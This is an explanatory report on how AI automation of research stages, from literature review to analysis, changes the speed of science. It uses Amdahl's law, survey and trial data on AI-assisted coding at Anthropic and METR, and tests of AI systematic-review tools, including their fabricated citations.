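# What follows if AI automates research, from literature review to experimental design

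## The stages of research and why their speed matters

Automated research is scientific work in which machines carry out tasks that scientists used to do themselves. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) defines automation as the use of technology to perform tasks with minimal human intervention. By that definition, science has used plenty of automation for decades. Computers replaced hand calculation in statistics, and a robotic laboratory system called Adam ran experiments on yeast and found which genes code for certain enzymes, without a scientist choosing each test. Automation can now help with a wider range of tasks. Large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can produce prose and computer code, have uses in nearly every part of a scientist's day. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) reports that AI is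 used to varying degrees at all stages of the scientific process. How much this speeds up science depends first on how much time each stage of a research project takes.

### The stages of a project

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a common blood-pressure drug slows liver scarring. The table follows this ordinary project from the first reading to the published paper. Its last column shows how the time was divided among the stages in eight real biomedical projects, which took 72 months on average. The figures come from a survey of the projects' senior researchers in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025).

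| Stage | What the liver team does | Average time in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | Reads what others have found about the drug and about liver scarring, and looks for the gap | 2.9 months (4%) |
| Hypothesis | Commits to a testable statement: mice on the drug will form less scar tissue | 3.8 months (5%) |
| Experimental design | Settles the dose, the number of mice, the control group and what to measure | 4.6 months (6%) |
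| Ethics approval and permits | Applies for permission to use animals | 2.3 months (3%) |
| Execution | Doses the mice for twelve weeks and collects tissue | 19.9 months (27%) |
| Analysis | Measures the scars, compares the groups and works out what the difference means | 18.3 months (25%) |
| Checking | Measures again without knowing which mice had the drug, reruns the code, repeats the test on fresh mice | no separate figure |
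| Writing up | Drafts the paper with its figures and references | 7.1 months (10%) |
| Publication | Submits the paper, answers the reviewers, revises | 13.6 months (19%) |

The sample is small, only eight people recalling their own successful projects, and their answers varied a lot. Publication took one of them one month and another 28. Checking has no separate figure because Hebenstreit and colleagues count validation as part of analysis, and peer review (the reading of a paper by outside experts before a journal accepts it) as part of publication. The stages also vary by field. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), which deals with research on the performance of computer systems, has five stages, none involving mice or an ethics board: formulate the problem, build a framework for testing solutions, devise a solution, evaluate it, and write the paper.

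Real projects often return to earlier stages in the table. If the drug has no effect at twelve weeks, the liver team may go back to the design and try a longer course. A reviewer may ask for a second control group, which requires ordering more mice. Agrawal and colleagues draw the process as a straight line for simplicity but acknowledge "substantial backtracking". They give the example of a scientist who sees, halfway through a design, that she should change the question. The University of California Museum of Paleontology (2012), in a teaching text on how science works, also describes the process as circling back on itself.

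The loops can take a lot of time. One of the eight surveyed researchers reported that their team had spent 12 months of laboratory work optimising the wrong thing. A tool that steered such a team away from its mistake would save a year in another stage, even if it made the hypothesis stage no faster. The researcher was unsure that an AI of human ability would have helped, and added that a robotic laboratory running day and night could waste money faster than a human one.

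### Automation and assistance

AI can automate the work at any of these stages or assist with it. Strictly speaking, a task is automated only when AI does it and no person does it too. When a person still does the task with AI's help, that is assistance, which economists often call augmentation. The liver team has automated its measurement of scar tissue if software outlines the tissue in every image and nobody checks the outlines, but if a technician corrects each outline, the software is assisting. A laboratory that reports that AI "does" its image analysis may mean either.

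Under assistance, the technician still spends hours on the project, and the work can go no faster than a person can look at images. Automation removes those hours, although some may come back later as checking. Agrawal and colleagues expect assistance to remain the main pattern for the next ten years or so, because they think machines will struggle with judgement: weighing conflicting aims, sensing what matters in a given context, and guessing at causes when data are sparse. They present this as a premise of their model. According to Musslick and colleagues, a task is hard to automate when its inputs are messy, when there are too many options to search, when it needs difficult robotics, or when nobody can state the goal precisely enough to give to a machine. By those criteria, fitting a statistical model is a good candidate for automation and choosing a research question is a poor one.

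### Project time, output and progress

Talk of AI "accelerating science" conflates three quantities. Project time is how long one project takes. Output is how much a laboratory produces in a year. Progress is how fast knowledge in a field grows.

Suppose AI frees enough of the liver team's hours to run four drug studies at once instead of one. Output quadruples, but each study takes as long as before because the mouse experiments still take twelve weeks and the journal still takes months. A patient waiting for the first result therefore waits just as long. And if the three extra drugs were long shots that nobody needed an answer about, the field has learned hardly more than it would have anyway.

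Published speed-ups are often gains in output. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in 8 days, roughly 40 times the pace of a chemist who needs half a day for each. The system handled 16 samples in parallel and ran through the night, so no single reaction had to run faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues warn against reading such figures as pure speed. Output gains have also been reported for papers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites an analysis of 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post before peer review) in which output per researcher rose by 23.7 to 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports on a fully automated system that produced 166 complete papers on 67 topics in AI, and points out that the capacity to evaluate papers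 need not grow with the capacity to write them.

Progress is much harder to count. In Princeton University's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), addressed to the offices of two US senators, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare the available measures. The number of papers has grown exponentially, and the number of researchers and their funding have also grown. Meanwhile, the share of findings that are disruptive is falling, recent Nobel Prizes increasingly reward decades-old discoveries, the rate at which new concepts enter the literature has not risen since the early 2000s, and scientists rate recent advances about as important as older ones. These are all proxies, and some are weak, since a backlog of discoveries awaiting a Nobel Prize would cause the same delay in a thriving field. Together, they still make it hard to believe that more papers mean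 proportionally more progress. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the gap between paper output and progress opened before scientists widely adopted AI, but they worry that making papers easier to produce will widen it.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of AI's part in this. Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify the papers that applied AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who did not. To measure breadth, the researchers mapped papers so that similar ones lay close together, then compared how wide an area a batch of papers covered. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller area, apparently because they concentrated on topics with plentiful data. Scientists' engagement with one another's work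 was also 22% lower.

These results need some care because most of the papers predate large language models. Productive scientists may also simply be quicker to adopt new tools, although the advantage persisted among people with similar early careers. The estimate of that advantage has changed too. Kapoor and Narayanan, citing the same study as it stood in mid-2025, give 67% more papers. The contraction of under 5% is small beside a threefold difference in output, and it does not show that fields learned more slowly. But the study does establish that individual output can rise while the range of questions narrows, which is reason enough not to use individual output as a measure of progress.

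### Amdahl's law

When one stage of a research project gets faster, the time saved on the whole project depends on how much of the total time that stage originally took. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl proposed this rule in 1967 for a problem in computing.

Call the stage's share of the total time s, and suppose the stage becomes k times faster. If the whole project used to take 1 unit of time, the untouched stages still take 1 − s, and the faster stage now takes s/k. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

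whole speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

As k grows without limit, the last term approaches zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1 / (1 − s). Removing a stage that takes 10% of the time makes the whole process 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, times as fast, and removing one that takes 50% makes it twice as fast. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on the use of AI in designing computer hardware, gives the example of a tool that makes 20% of the work 20 times faster. This speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.235, and an infinitely fast tool would raise that to 1.25.

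In the survey of biomedical projects, writing up took 10% of the average project, so an AI that produced finished manuscripts instantly would cut the total from 72 months to 65. An instant literature review would make the whole project 1.04 times as fast. No single stage took half the time, but reading, hypothesis, design, analysis and writing together took almost exactly half. An AI that did all of them instantly would double the speed, and the project would still last three years. Laboratory work, which took 27% of the original project, would take 56% of the shortened one and become the bottleneck, the stage that limits the overall pace when the others get faster.

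The formula is exact for one fixed project whose stages follow one another, but needs care elsewhere. In practice, stages overlap. The liver team, for example, can analyse its first batch of tissue while the second batch of mice is still on the drug. When AI speeds up several stages at once, s has to cover all of them, and the ceiling rises. Economists' models with many complementary tasks also include bottlenecks, but don't require the tasks to happen in a strict sequence.

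The project need not be fixed, either. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to people working with AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps). It treats the novel part of a job, which a human has to think through, as the part that extra agents cannot shorten. It then considers a counterpoint known as Gustafson's law, in which extra capacity is used to do more jobs in the same time rather than to finish the same job sooner. According to the paper, these additional jobs are routine, so output can grow as Gustafson's law permits while progress on new questions remains slow.

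Amdahl's law also covers only the time research takes, not its quality. Agrawal and colleagues model scientific productivity as the product of four terms, for generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. Doubling any term doubles productivity, however little time that stage takes. Choosing better hypotheses could therefore matter far more than their 5% share of project time in the survey suggests. Amdahl's law fits if AI does the same work sooner, while the product model fits if AI's work at one stage raises the yield of all later stages.

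### Why the pace matters

The speed of research determines when powerful technologies arrive. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. At that rate, a cure or a weapon expected in fifty years would arrive in five. The same year, the economist Daron Acemoglu left revolutionary changes to the process of science out of his estimates because he thought them unlikely within ten years. Agrawal and colleagues, who quote both men, advise some skepticism about forecasts from executives who are raising money, and think it is too early to say which side is right.

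The pace of research also affects how long institutions have to respond. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI policymakers, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Faster research worsens this dilemma because the technology changes while evidence about the previous version is still coming in. The dilemma could worsen further if AI systems begin to speed up their own development.

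The relative speed of dangerous and protective research also matters. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) points out that faster science may turn out well or badly overall. Amdahl's law suggests one way it could turn out badly. Protective work often includes waiting that no tool can shorten. A vaccine trial, for example, has to follow its patients for as long as immunity takes to show. If AI cuts the time to design a pathogen by more than it cuts the time to test the vaccine, the defenders fall further behind even though both sides have sped up.

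A funder or official who wants to judge the effects of automating research has to start by measuring how much of each stage AI does and how much time that saves. The next step is to combine the stages and find the one that limits the overall speed. After that, they have to ask how many of the faster results survive checking, because wrong results increase output without adding knowledge. For research on AI itself, they also have to account for better systems speeding up further research. Only then do they have a basis for estimating dates, and decisions about safety, limits and funding depend on those dates.

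## Measuring how much of a stage AI does and how much time it saves

The share of a stage that AI does differs from the time it saves there. Amdahl's formula needs the time saved, but companies mostly publish shares of work, which they can read from their computer logs. Converting a share into a speed-up requires assumptions, which often affect the result more than the share does. An assessor can use five kinds of measurement.

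| Measurement | What it shows | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work, from company logs | How much of the work passes through AI | AI may add work instead of replacing it, and a large share can save little time |
| Output counts, such as lines of code or papers | How much people produce | Counts ignore quality |
| Workers' own estimates | A quick, broad picture, including work that no log records | People misjudge how long the work would have taken without AI |
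| Controlled trials | The effect of AI on the time a task takes | People who depend on AI refuse to work without it |
| Benchmark scores | What a system can do on fixed tasks with known answers | Real work is messier, and a score contains no time saved |

Most of the available data is about software, and a lot of it comes from Anthropic. Writing and running code is much of the execution stage for a computer scientist. The liver team spends that stage dosing mice, so we can infer little about their execution stage from this data.

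### Shares of the work and counts of output

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The company notes that its system for attributing lines has gaps and that the lines not credited to Claude include some that other software generated automatically, so 80% is more likely to be too low than too high. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

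To convert the share into time saved, suppose writing code used to take half of an engineer's week, every line took equally long, and Claude's lines now take no human time. Claude then saves 80% of that half, or 40% of the week, so the speed-up is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. If writing code took only a fifth of the week, the speed-up is about 1.19. Time spent reading Claude's code lowers both speed-ups.

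The calculation also assumes that Claude writes code that engineers would otherwise have written themselves, but Anthropic's output figures suggest that most of Claude's code is extra. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, it wrote about 6.4 times as much code per day as the engineer merged in 2024. At the 2024 pace, the engineer could have written less than a sixth of Claude's code in the same time.

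Extra code can be valuable without saving time. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. But according to Anthropic, this kind of work would not have been done otherwise, so the fixes made the company's product more reliable without saving anyone four years of work.

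Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It also says it does not reward staff for writing more lines. The baseline is unclear too, because the company compares 2026 with 2024 in one place and with all of 2021 to 2025 in another. Output per engineer had already started to climb in 2025, so the increase cannot be exactly eightfold against both.

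Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has analysed what an eightfold rise in code output implies for research. One case in the discussion of his analysis assumes that coding used to take half of the working time and that every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. Under those assumptions, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that coding used to take at least seven-eighths of the time, or that engineers now write more code for each decision they make. The second seems more likely, since people try more ideas when each takes less effort. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling assumptions and conclusion.

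Lines of code miss the parts of research that are not code. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index rates tasks on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes the two levels that matter most for now:

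- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of the task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or above, and no measured area had reached AL5. Anthropic notes that its own models did the rating. If they rated some "collaborates" work as "leads", the 26% is too high. An outside team could test this by rating a random sample of the same tasks by hand. The index also leaves out the hours people spend supervising, so nobody can calculate a speed-up from it alone.

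### Workers' own estimates

Asking people how much faster they work avoids some of these problems, because they know about their meetings, failed attempts and checking. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have done anyway, which should exclude extra work like the 800 fixes.

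Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than reported. It suspects that many respondents did not think carefully about the question's subtleties, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still considers a severalfold gain plausible for a significant fraction of its technical staff.

In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey results cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its objections included the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. METR also noted that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The March poll was a different survey, but this last objection applies to self-reports in general.

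The question "how much more productive are you?" has several meanings. An engineer might finish tasks three times as fast but produce only slightly more value, because the freed hours go to things that hardly matter. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) therefore asked one question about the increase in speed and three about the increase in value. METR regards surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, since they are cheap and can address questions that experiments cannot.

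### Controlled trials

A randomised trial can measure time saved without relying on anyone's guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, most of them short enough to finish in an hour or two, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up.

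That result is now out of date as a measure of speed, because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR, 2026). The table converts them into speed-ups, where a figure below 1 means AI slowed people down.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
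|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The central estimate for the returning developers moved from a slowdown to a speed-up, although both new intervals include zero. People online soon announced an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected that METR had not claimed this, because it considered its data too compromised to give a reliable result.

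Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR probably made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, so tenfold speed-ups like these are missing from the data. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI.

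These gaps all hide large speed-ups, so METR thinks its figures are probably a lower bound. It is harder to tell which way other problems bias the figures. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, which made it hard to say how long any one task took. Some also wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the two times were not for the same work.

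*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and finds speed-ups between 5% and 25% depending on the context, against 6% for the whole sample. A calculation designed to lean towards high speed-ups, to gauge the effect of the missing work, gives 20%, still far below the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll. The trial does not support a gain that large, but it cannot refute the poll either, because Anthropic's researchers are a different population and were estimating the effect of a newer and stronger model.

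METR is considering several changes to its study design to fix these problems. It could pay more for shorter, more intense experiments, give everyone the same fixed tasks, or assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last option would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would drive away even more of those who refuse to work without AI and require more participants to detect the same effect. As AI improves, the hardest people to study this way will be its heaviest users, whose gains matter most to a forecaster.

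### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks test the AI system alone, so they don't require finding willing people. Scores have risen quickly. On SWE-bench, which gives a model a real codebase and a bug report and asks for a fix, scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. An assessor can use these scores to judge which tasks AI could take over, but not whether anyone has handed those tasks over or how long checking the AI's work takes. Anthropic's tests of how well Claude speeds up training code and picks the next step in a research session have the same limit.

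Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect real-world automation, and propose additional metrics. One is the capital share of AI research spending, the portion spent on things such as computers instead of salaries. An auditor could check this in a company's accounts. But the share also rises when a company buys more chips for the same number of researchers, so it needs to be interpreted alongside other data.

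Benchmarks are a better guide to the pace of research when assessors track scores over time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

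Other choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but no one can determine the cause from the trend in scores alone.

Staff estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model estimated they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The 12 is a person's productivity relative to working without AI, while the 1.9 is the company's progress relative to a period when its staff already had AI. Progress also depends on things other than staff output, such as computing power.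 Both figures could therefore be right, but a forecaster who used 12 as the speed-up of AI progress would overestimate it about sixfold.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but defended them by saying the details could help other developers go faster. He also agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

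### From a task to a finished product

Gains on a single task tend to be larger than gains in producing something people can use, because the later steps may not speed up as much. As Anthropic's engineers produced more code, human code review became a new bottleneck. The company also reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

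A count of releases could understate the gain if each release contained more improvements than before. An assessor could check whether more people use the software, though users may take time to notice that it has improved. Laboratories can face a similar measurement problem when a tool produces drafts, analyses or candidate molecules faster than anyone can check them.

### A procedure for measuring a speed-up

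Suppose the liver team wants to know what it gains from software that outlines scar tissue in its images. The team can find out in four steps.

1. **Choose the unit.** The team should decide whether it is measuring hours of work or days on the calendar. Saving a technician's hours shortens the project only if the next stage was waiting for them. The unit also has to be a whole piece of work, such as a measured batch of images, because "one outline" leaves out the set-up.

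2. **Fix the baseline.** The comparison should be with the same batch, measured by the same technician to the same standard without the software. If the team wants to run a small trial, it should list every batch before tossing a coin to decide which ones get the software, and then finish all of them. This prevents the selection that spoiled METR's data.

3. **Count the time spent checking and correcting.** Say a batch takes 40 hours by hand. With the software, the technician spends 2 hours on set-up, 8 on checking the outlines and 6 on correcting them. The speed-up is 40 / 16, or 2.5. Counting only the set-up would give 20. If the team later finds errors and has to measure some images again, those hours belong in the total too.

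4. **Measure finished work.** The team should count batches that pass a blind second measurement, and then look at when the whole study is done. The software saves 24 hours per batch. With five batches, that comes to 120 hours, or three working weeks for one technician. In a project that lasts 72 months, even if every one of those hours shortens the calendar, the speed-up of the whole is about 1.01.

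## Literature review

The strictest form of literature review is the systematic review, in which a team sets rules in advance for choosing studies and documents every step so that others can repeat the work. In medicine, a systematic review usually takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*. The longest part is screening, when two or three people read the titles and abstracts of tens of thousands of papers to find the few relevant ones. Because the reviewers record each decision, researchers can compare it with an AI system's decision on the same paper.

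### How the systems work

A review has four steps: searching for papers, screening them, extracting data from those that pass, and synthesising the results. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system that does the first three and then sorts the studies into categories.

ReviewPilot splits the researcher's question into concepts, lists alternative terms for each, and builds a search query that requires at least one term for every concept. For the liver team, a paper would have to mention one of the drug's names and a term such as "fibrosis" or "scarring". The researcher can edit the query before the system runs it on three databases.

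To screen papers, a language model compares each title and abstract with the team's rules. It gives a one-sentence reason and one of five labels, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". The system discards only papers with the two "exclude" labels, so doubtful papers still get a full reading.

The system downloads each remaining paper and extracts its data into a table. For the liver team, the table might hold the dose, the number of mice and the change in scarring. The system also quotes a sentence as evidence for each entry. If software finds the quoted sentence in the paper, it marks the entry "verified". As Xue and colleagues point out, this shows that the sentence is in the paper, but not that it supports the entry.

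Synthesis is where invented references used to be worst, because language models wrote them from memory. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, asked three models for sources without letting them search, and 78 to 98% of the papers they named did not exist. OpenScholar, the system that Asai and colleagues built, instead looks up passages before it writes:

1. The developers cut 45 million open-access papers into blocks of about 250 words. They converted each block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that blocks on similar subjects have similar numbers.
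2. When a user asks a question, software converts the question in the same way and fetches the 100 closest blocks. It adds results from keyword and web searches.
3. A second model reads each block alongside the question and ranks them. The best ten go to the language model that writes the answer.
4. That model ties each citation to one of the blocks. It then criticises its own draft, searches again if something is missing, and looks for claims that still lack a citation.

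In the same test, all the papers OpenScholar cited were real. But its citation accuracy, which measures whether citations support the claims made, was between 38 and 63 out of 100 on questions that needed several papers, depending on the version and the subject. Asai and colleagues think this measure may be too strict because it ignores support from citations in neighbouring sentences.

### Tests against human reviewers

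Screening tests measure sensitivity, or recall, which is the share of relevant papers the screener keeps, and specificity, which is the share of irrelevant papers it discards.

The strongest results compared with humans come from otto-SR, which Christian Cao and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. On 32,357 records from five reviews, otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7%, versus 81.7% for graduate-level human researchers. Specificity was about 98% for both. The system also extracted 93.1% of data points correctly, versus 79.7% for the humans.

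The team then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, a leading organisation in the field. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies where the original reviewers had found 64, and in the median review it wrongly excluded none. After people had verified the data, two of the pooled results became statistically significant and one lost significance. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews, since otto-SR was also updating them.

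Cao (2026), in a conference abstract with the same title, says the 12 reviews took two days and represented about 12 work-years of traditional labour. Cao gives no figure for the hours people spent on verification, and if the two days exclude those hours, the comparison overstates the saving. Outsiders also cannot easily rerun the test, because the developers had not released the system as of 2026 (UBC Wiki, *Otto-SR*).

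Whether otto-SR outperforms people depends on the human reviewers it is compared with. Elicit, a company that sells review software, reports 97% sensitivity and 93% specificity for its own abstract screening, compared with 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity for two human reviewers working together. By that standard, humans miss fewer papers than either system. Elicit's human baseline and the one used for otto-SR differ by 16 points of sensitivity, far more than the two AI systems do. Reviewers can always raise their sensitivity by keeping doubtful papers, but this produces more false alarms, so a single pair of figures is weak evidence of how well people screen.

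ReviewPilot did less well. Xue and colleagues tested it with three inexpensive recent models on 5,614 records about four infectious diseases, of which experts had judged 854 relevant. Judging from their figures, it kept 87 to 91% of the relevant records and missed roughly 80 to 110. They had tuned the system on the same records, so it may do worse on a new review. Screening 1,000 records cost between $0.23 and $1.06 in model fees.

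All these figures describe papers that someone had already found. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) tested the search itself by comparing the results of four widely available AI tools with a librarian's. When queried in ordinary language, the tools often returned too few papers, and their results overlapped little with the librarian's. Structured queries helped, but repeated runs still gave different sets of papers. Retrieving full texts can also be a problem. In a trial review of AI in biomedicine, ReviewPilot could not download 336 of the 1,705 papers it had kept.

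These losses compound. If a search finds 80% of the relevant papers, the screener keeps 95% of those, and the system can download 80% of what remains, the review includes only 61% of the relevant papers. An official who reads "95% sensitivity" in a sales brochure should also ask about the search and download rates.

Tests of synthesis have produced conflicting results. Asai and colleagues had 16 scientists compare OpenScholar's answers to 108 questions with answers that experts had spent about an hour each writing. The scientists preferred the AI answer 51% of the time when OpenScholar used a small model and 70% when it used GPT-4o. The AI answers were at least twice as long, but when the researchers shortened a sample of the GPT-4o answers, the shortened versions still won or tied in 75% of cases. These figures come from the 2024 preprint; *Nature* published the study in February 2026 (University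 of Washington, *In a study AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources*, 2026).

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, got the opposite result. They showed 105 researchers pairs of anonymous reviews on AI topics that matched their expertise. AI systems won only 208 of the 904 decisive comparisons with human drafts, or 23.0%. The best system, GPT-5.2, nearly matched humans at supporting its claims with citations, but was much worse at organising a field into sensible categories and at finding gaps worth studying. The results probably differ in large part because OpenScholar answered single questions, while these systems had to survey whole fields.

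Newer systems may have closed some of that gap. *DeepSurvey* (2026) reports that experts preferred its surveys to human ones in 83.3% of comparisons. That result comes from the system's developers, so the question remains open at least until an independent blind test includes the system.

### What a good screener costs and misses

Suppose the liver team's search returns 5,000 abstracts, of which 50 are relevant. A screener with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity would, on average, sort them like this:

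| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 47.5 | 148.5 | 196 |
| Discarded | 2.5 | 4,801.5 | 4,804 |
| Total | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |

The screener finds about 48 of the 50 relevant papers and raises about 149 false alarms. Three-quarters of the papers it keeps are irrelevant, even though its specificity is 97%, because irrelevant papers outnumber relevant ones by 99 to 1. If a person needs ten minutes to check each full paper, the roughly 196 papers take 33 hours, 25 of them spent on false alarms. Screening by hand would still take longer, since two people who each spent half a minute on every abstract would need 83 hours between them before they opened a full paper.

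The two or three missed studies are harder to deal with, because nobody sees them. If the team rereads a random 500 of the discarded abstracts, it has only about a one in four chance of finding any of them. A better check is to collect papers the team already knows are relevant, for example from the references of older reviews, and see whether the screener keeps them.

Missing two small studies out of 50 will hardly change an average. An omission matters more if the missing study is the largest trial or the only one to report a rare harm, or if the pooled result is close to the threshold for statistical significance. It also matters when the team is checking whether anyone has done an experiment before, since missing a single paper can make the answer wrong.

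### How reviews fail

Invented references are the easiest failure to detect, yet they now turn up in published medical papers. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* covers an audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. They checked 97.1 million references and flagged 4,046, or only one in 24,000, as fabricated because the titles appeared in none of four large databases. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, and the rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Topaz's team suspects language models but does not rule out other causes, such as businesses that sell fake papers. In *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz told CBS News that an AI tool had put a fake reference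 into one of his own papers, and that it got past several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

Giving a model access to the web reduces the problem, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that such models still fabricated 3 to 13% of the web addresses they cited. The simplest check is to search for the title. A real author's name doesn't show that a reference is real, because fakes often attach real names to made-up titles, as *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes. A wrong DOI, the code that identifies a paper online, is weak evidence that a paper is fake. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) found that the DOI is the detail models most often get wrong about papers that do exist.

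None of these checks catches a misread paper. Someone has to compare the claim with the cited passage, which is easier when the system supplies the exact sentence. A team can check every claim its decision depends on and a random sample of the rest.

Missing negative results are a deeper problem, because careful reading can't reveal them. Suppose ten groups test the liver drug, two see less scarring, and only those two publish. An AI system could find both papers, quote them accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion. The usual remedy is to search registers where researchers announce trials before they start, and ask what happened to those that were never published. ReviewPilot's trial reviews searched databases of papers but no registers.

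A review can also accurately report the findings of unreliable studies, including machine-written ones. Reviewers guard against this by rating each study's risk of bias. Otto-SR agreed closely with the reference ratings on two standard checklists and less closely on a third. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects research on these tools, concludes that general-purpose language models are not yet good enough to make such judgements alone. Errors that get through can spread when later reviews and AI agents use the first review as their source. One warning sign is a claim with many citations that all lead back to the same study.

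### What faster reading is worth

In Hebenstreit and colleagues' survey, reading took so little time that even an instant review would barely shorten most projects. The direct saving is large, however, when the review is the whole project. The New Republic reports that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, even accelerated reviews were often out of date by the time they were published.

The indirect gains for other researchers may be larger, and one of them is less duplicated work. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* describes research agents that already search the literature to check whether an idea is new. If another group had tried the same dose without success and published the result, the liver team could learn this in an afternoon and save twelve weeks of mouse work.

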